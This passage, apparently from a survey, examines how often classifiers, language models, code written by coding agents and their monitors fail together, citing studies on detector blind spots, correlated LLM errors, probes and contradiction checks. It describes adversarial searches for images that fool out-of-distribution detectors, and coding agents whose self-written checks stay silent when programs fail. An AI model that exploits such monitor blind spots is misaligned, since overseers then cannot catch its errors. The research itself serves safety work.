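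The largest gain came from ALIGN, a network trained on a different collection to match images with captions. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of images, ALIGN on 75.5%, and the two combined on 83.4%. ALIGN must therefore have been right on at least about 29% of the images ResNet-50 got wrong, ignoring the few cases where the combination can be right even though both networks are wrong.

However, disagreement with such a network also raises many false alarms. Two equally accurate networks make the same number of errors, so for every error the second network exposes by giving the right answer, it also causes one of the first network's right answers to be flagged by giving a wrong one. With ALIGN as the monitor, at least 10% of ResNet-50's right answers would raise false alarms.

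Changing only the architecture may achieve little if the difficulty lies in the data. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier, from random forests to transformers, to recognise 16 types of land cover in an aerial image that records 204 wavelengths of light for each pixel. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 of the 39,191 test pixels in all five training runs. If the classifiers had failed independently, all ten would have missed only about 38 of the same pixels in a single run, even if each had been wrong on half of the test pixels.

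In one of the five runs, mistaking one particular land type for another accounted for 83% of the errors on the pixels that every classifier got wrong. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two types are too similar in the recorded light for any of the classifiers to separate. The study covers a single scene, so it doesn't show how common such ambiguity is.

### Whether one detector's blind spots defeat another

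Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, searched for the unfamiliar images that each detector was worst at catching and tested whether those images also fooled other detectors. Most comparisons report only how many unfamiliar images each detector misses. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers and celebrity faces.

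An image generator trained on the unfamiliar collection turned a list of 64 numbers into a new image of a house number or face. For each detector, the search changed the list at random over 2,000 steps, favouring changes that made the detector score the image as more familiar. The search kept the image with the most familiar score, and Yoon and colleagues then ran the other detectors on these images.

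Detectors with nearly perfect scores scored much lower on the worst cases found for them. Outlier Exposure, a classifier trained to give low confidence on a set of extra unfamiliar images, had an AUROC of 99.7% on ordinary house numbers but 62% on its worst cases. For CSI, which measures distances between features learned without class labels, the AUROC fell from 99.8% to 89%.

The worst cases transferred more easily between detectors of similar design, such as classifiers with the same structure. Outlier Exposure and CSI, which differ greatly, each detected the other's worst cases. Two more detectors, one based on the Mahalanobis distance, also failed on images found for other detectors.

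Outlier Exposure and CSI may complement each other partly because Outlier Exposure used extra training images, and not only because their designs differ. The search shows that blind spots exist but not how often a camera would encounter them. CSI took 267 seconds to process 10,000 small images and Outlier Exposure took 1.8, so running both takes far more computation than running Outlier Exposure alone.

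### Language models from different developers

Developers often use one language model to check another, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, from Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

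| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The first column matters more for a monitor that compares answers. With an average pair of models from Helm, such a monitor would have raised no alarm on 60% of the questions that both models got wrong.

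Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models' errors alike. Sharing a developer raised the agreement between their errors by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with that information.

If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimates imply 13.5 points more agreement on Helm and 5 points more on Hugging Face. Choosing a monitor from another company therefore helps less if both companies' models are very accurate.

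Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample answered wrongly. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes at least some of this agreement to flaws in the test.

Kim and colleagues also used single models as judges that accept an answer only if it matches their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions that the judges got wrong. A weak external monitor can thus raise false alarms on questions that the monitored model gets right and the monitor gets wrong.

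### Adding more models

Pairwise correlations cannot reveal how often a larger group will fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this for three or more models, and a small example makes it concrete. Three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as independence predicts. These figures fit two very different patterns:

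- On every question, either exactly one model is wrong or all three are. If the four possible combinations are equally common, all three fail together on 25% of questions.
- On every question, either no model is wrong or exactly two are. If the four combinations are equally common, all three never fail together.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate rests on few cases and has a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Choosing among the models' answers could not have produced a correct one on these 17 problems, but a monitor might still have detected the failure if the wrong answers differed.

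### Accuracy against independence

A monitor from another family of models may have less correlated errors but more of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this trade-off with 15 open models from five families. Pairs of models judged whether claims were true, and the researchers counted how often both accepted a false claim. That rate is

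p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (phi, as before).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, both accept the same false claim 3.7% of the time. Replacing the second model with one from another family might lower ρ to 0.2. But if the new model accepts 15% of false claims, the rate at which both accept the same false claim only falls to 3.6%.

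The measurements followed this pattern. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgement with linear probes on its activations, fitted in two different ways:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, first kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Both accept a false claim, first kind | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation, second kind of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Both accept a false claim, second kind | 8.4% | 8.9% |

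Two of the families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Leaving them out removed the difference in accuracy, but pairing across families still reduced joint errors by only 0.9 points with the first kind of probe and not at all with the second.

Reading activations instead of the models' written answers helped more. With both methods set to accept the same share of claims, the first kind of probe reduced joint acceptance of false claims from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. Within each pair of models, the less accurate probe still exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

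### Programs written by language models

A monitor can also be an ordinary program, and language models now make it cheap to write several versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* points out that cost was a major obstacle when people had to write every version.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI programmers instead of human ones. They gave the original specification to 23 language models running in five coding tools, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

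Twenty-seven programs never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using a different programming language or coding tool gave little protection against shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs made with different coding tools.

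The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is sometimes enough. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Because the answer is yes or no, two programs that get it wrong give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers cannot expose the mistake.

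Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, a threefold reduction, compared with an average of 19-fold for Knight and Leveson's human-written programs. The published counts suggest that the reduction was smaller because many of the new programs failed on the same inputs. If 18 of the 48 programs shared the same 419 failing inputs, 5,406 of the possible trios would contain at least two of those 18 and so fail on all 419. This is close to the experiment's result, in which 5,452 trios failed at least once and the worst failed 419 times.

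These results come from one specification, with one program for each combination of model, tool and language. The task has appeared in the research literature since the 1980s, so the models may have learned from some of the same discussions of it.

### Another sensor

Another network or program that receives the same input gains no new information about the scene, but a different sensor can provide it. If the recorded light is the same for Faghih and colleagues' two land types, no classifier could reliably separate them from that light alone, but measuring something else might distinguish them.

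However, separate sensors do not guarantee high coverage, as the driving simulation with the laser-ranging monitor showed. A laser scan also can't show whether a traffic light is red, only how far away objects such as cars are. Thick fog can degrade both camera images and laser scans, so the two may still fail together.

### Combining a rule with activations

A hand-written rule does not learn shortcuts from training data, so it might fail differently from an internal monitor. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) combined such a rule with an internal monitor on GPT-2 small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. The test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary".

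The internal monitor flagged a sentence when a feature associated with a particular name was strongly active. The rule looked for the name that occurred twice and chose the other one. Both methods found every sentence in which the monitored name was the right continuation. The internal monitor also flagged 1% of the sentences that did not contain that name, rising to 3% when the sentences used new content words and 4% when they had a new structure. Requiring both methods to agree eliminated the false alarms.

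Munigety credits this to uncorrelated failures, but the rule alone had no false alarms, so the combination did no better. The rule did so well because Munigety had tuned it to the sentence patterns in the test. The experiment also can't measure how often a model and its monitor fail together, because it tested whether the methods detected a name, not whether they caught GPT-2's mistakes.

Munigety's cost calculation shows that requiring agreement can cost more than using the internal monitor alone. It assumes that the rule fails on 5% of queries, that 2% of queries contain an error, and that each missed error costs $50. The internal monitor alone catches 99% of errors, while the combination catches at most 94%. Missing the other 6% costs about $60 per 1,000 queries, while the internal monitor alone costs about $9 in total.

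### Checking for contradictions

Some rules can detect a model's errors without anyone knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims so that exactly one in each pair was true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they must have made the same error.

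After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found that this rule exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It could not expose cases where a model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other.

For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. Training a probe on both claims of each pair tends to make its answers consistent, which can remove the contradictions without removing the errors. A rule of this kind may therefore catch fewer errors as the monitored system becomes more consistent.

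### Checks that stay silent

The problems a rule catches depend on what its author chose to check. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied AI agents that write a program for a task, run it, and revise it after failures. The researchers also told the agents to write checks on whatever the program relied on, then changed the environment in ways that left the task possible. They counted a failure when a program lost more than half of its original performance.

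They compared the programs' own checks with two outside monitors. One, the outcome rule, raised an alarm if the number of successes fell below half of its usual average. The other learned the normal ranges of many recorded variables from 20 ordinary runs and raised an alarm when a run left those ranges. These are the shares of failures missed for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

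| Task | Failures | Own checks | Outcome rule | Normal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Adjusting computer capacity | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| Daily reports from apps | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

One Seaquest program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check never ran and raised no alarm, even though the program rescued nobody. The runway detector's internal monitor may have failed in the same way when the network drew no box.

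The outside monitors also had weaknesses. The outcome rule works only if the system can observe whether it succeeded, and the report-writing programs could not check whether their reports were correct. Like the external monitors in the runway experiment, the normal-range monitor reacted to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. It raised an alarm in 40% to 100% of cases, depending on the task, when the environment changed but the program still worked. In Craftax it also raised an alarm on 68% of days with no change.

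The same model wrote both the program and its checks, but that alone does not explain the misses. When the researchers told Codex that only its checks would call it back to make repairs, the share of failures that new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in report writing. Three open models given the same explanation in report writing still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

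The lack of a report mattered because Codex could usually fix the problem. When called back without being told what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest and all 92 in the capacity and report-writing tasks.

Outside Seaquest, each result in the table comes from only three to six programs. Even in Seaquest, five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 failures across all the programs studied. The monitored systems were also ordinary programs, so the experiment does not show how often hand-written checks would miss a neural network's errors.

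### What safety standards ask

Safety standards for cars and aircraft require engineers to justify a claim of independence. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, lets them divide a demanding safety requirement between two components and develop each to a less strict level, but only if the components are sufficiently independent. Engineers must check whether any single cause could make both components fail, and whether a failure of one could make the other fail.

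ARP4754, the corresponding guidance for developing aircraft systems, distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functional independence means the two parts perform different functions, which reduces the risk that one mistaken requirement affects both. Development independence means the parts themselves differ, which reduces the risk of a common design mistake.

An internal monitor would be hard to defend as independent under either document, because all its inputs come from the guarded network's weights. A second network built by a separate team would be easier to defend. But if both teams used the same training data, the networks could share the kind of error that Faghih and colleagues found, which engineers could miss if they analyzed only the designs. They would then also need to run both networks on the same difficult inputs and count how often both fail.
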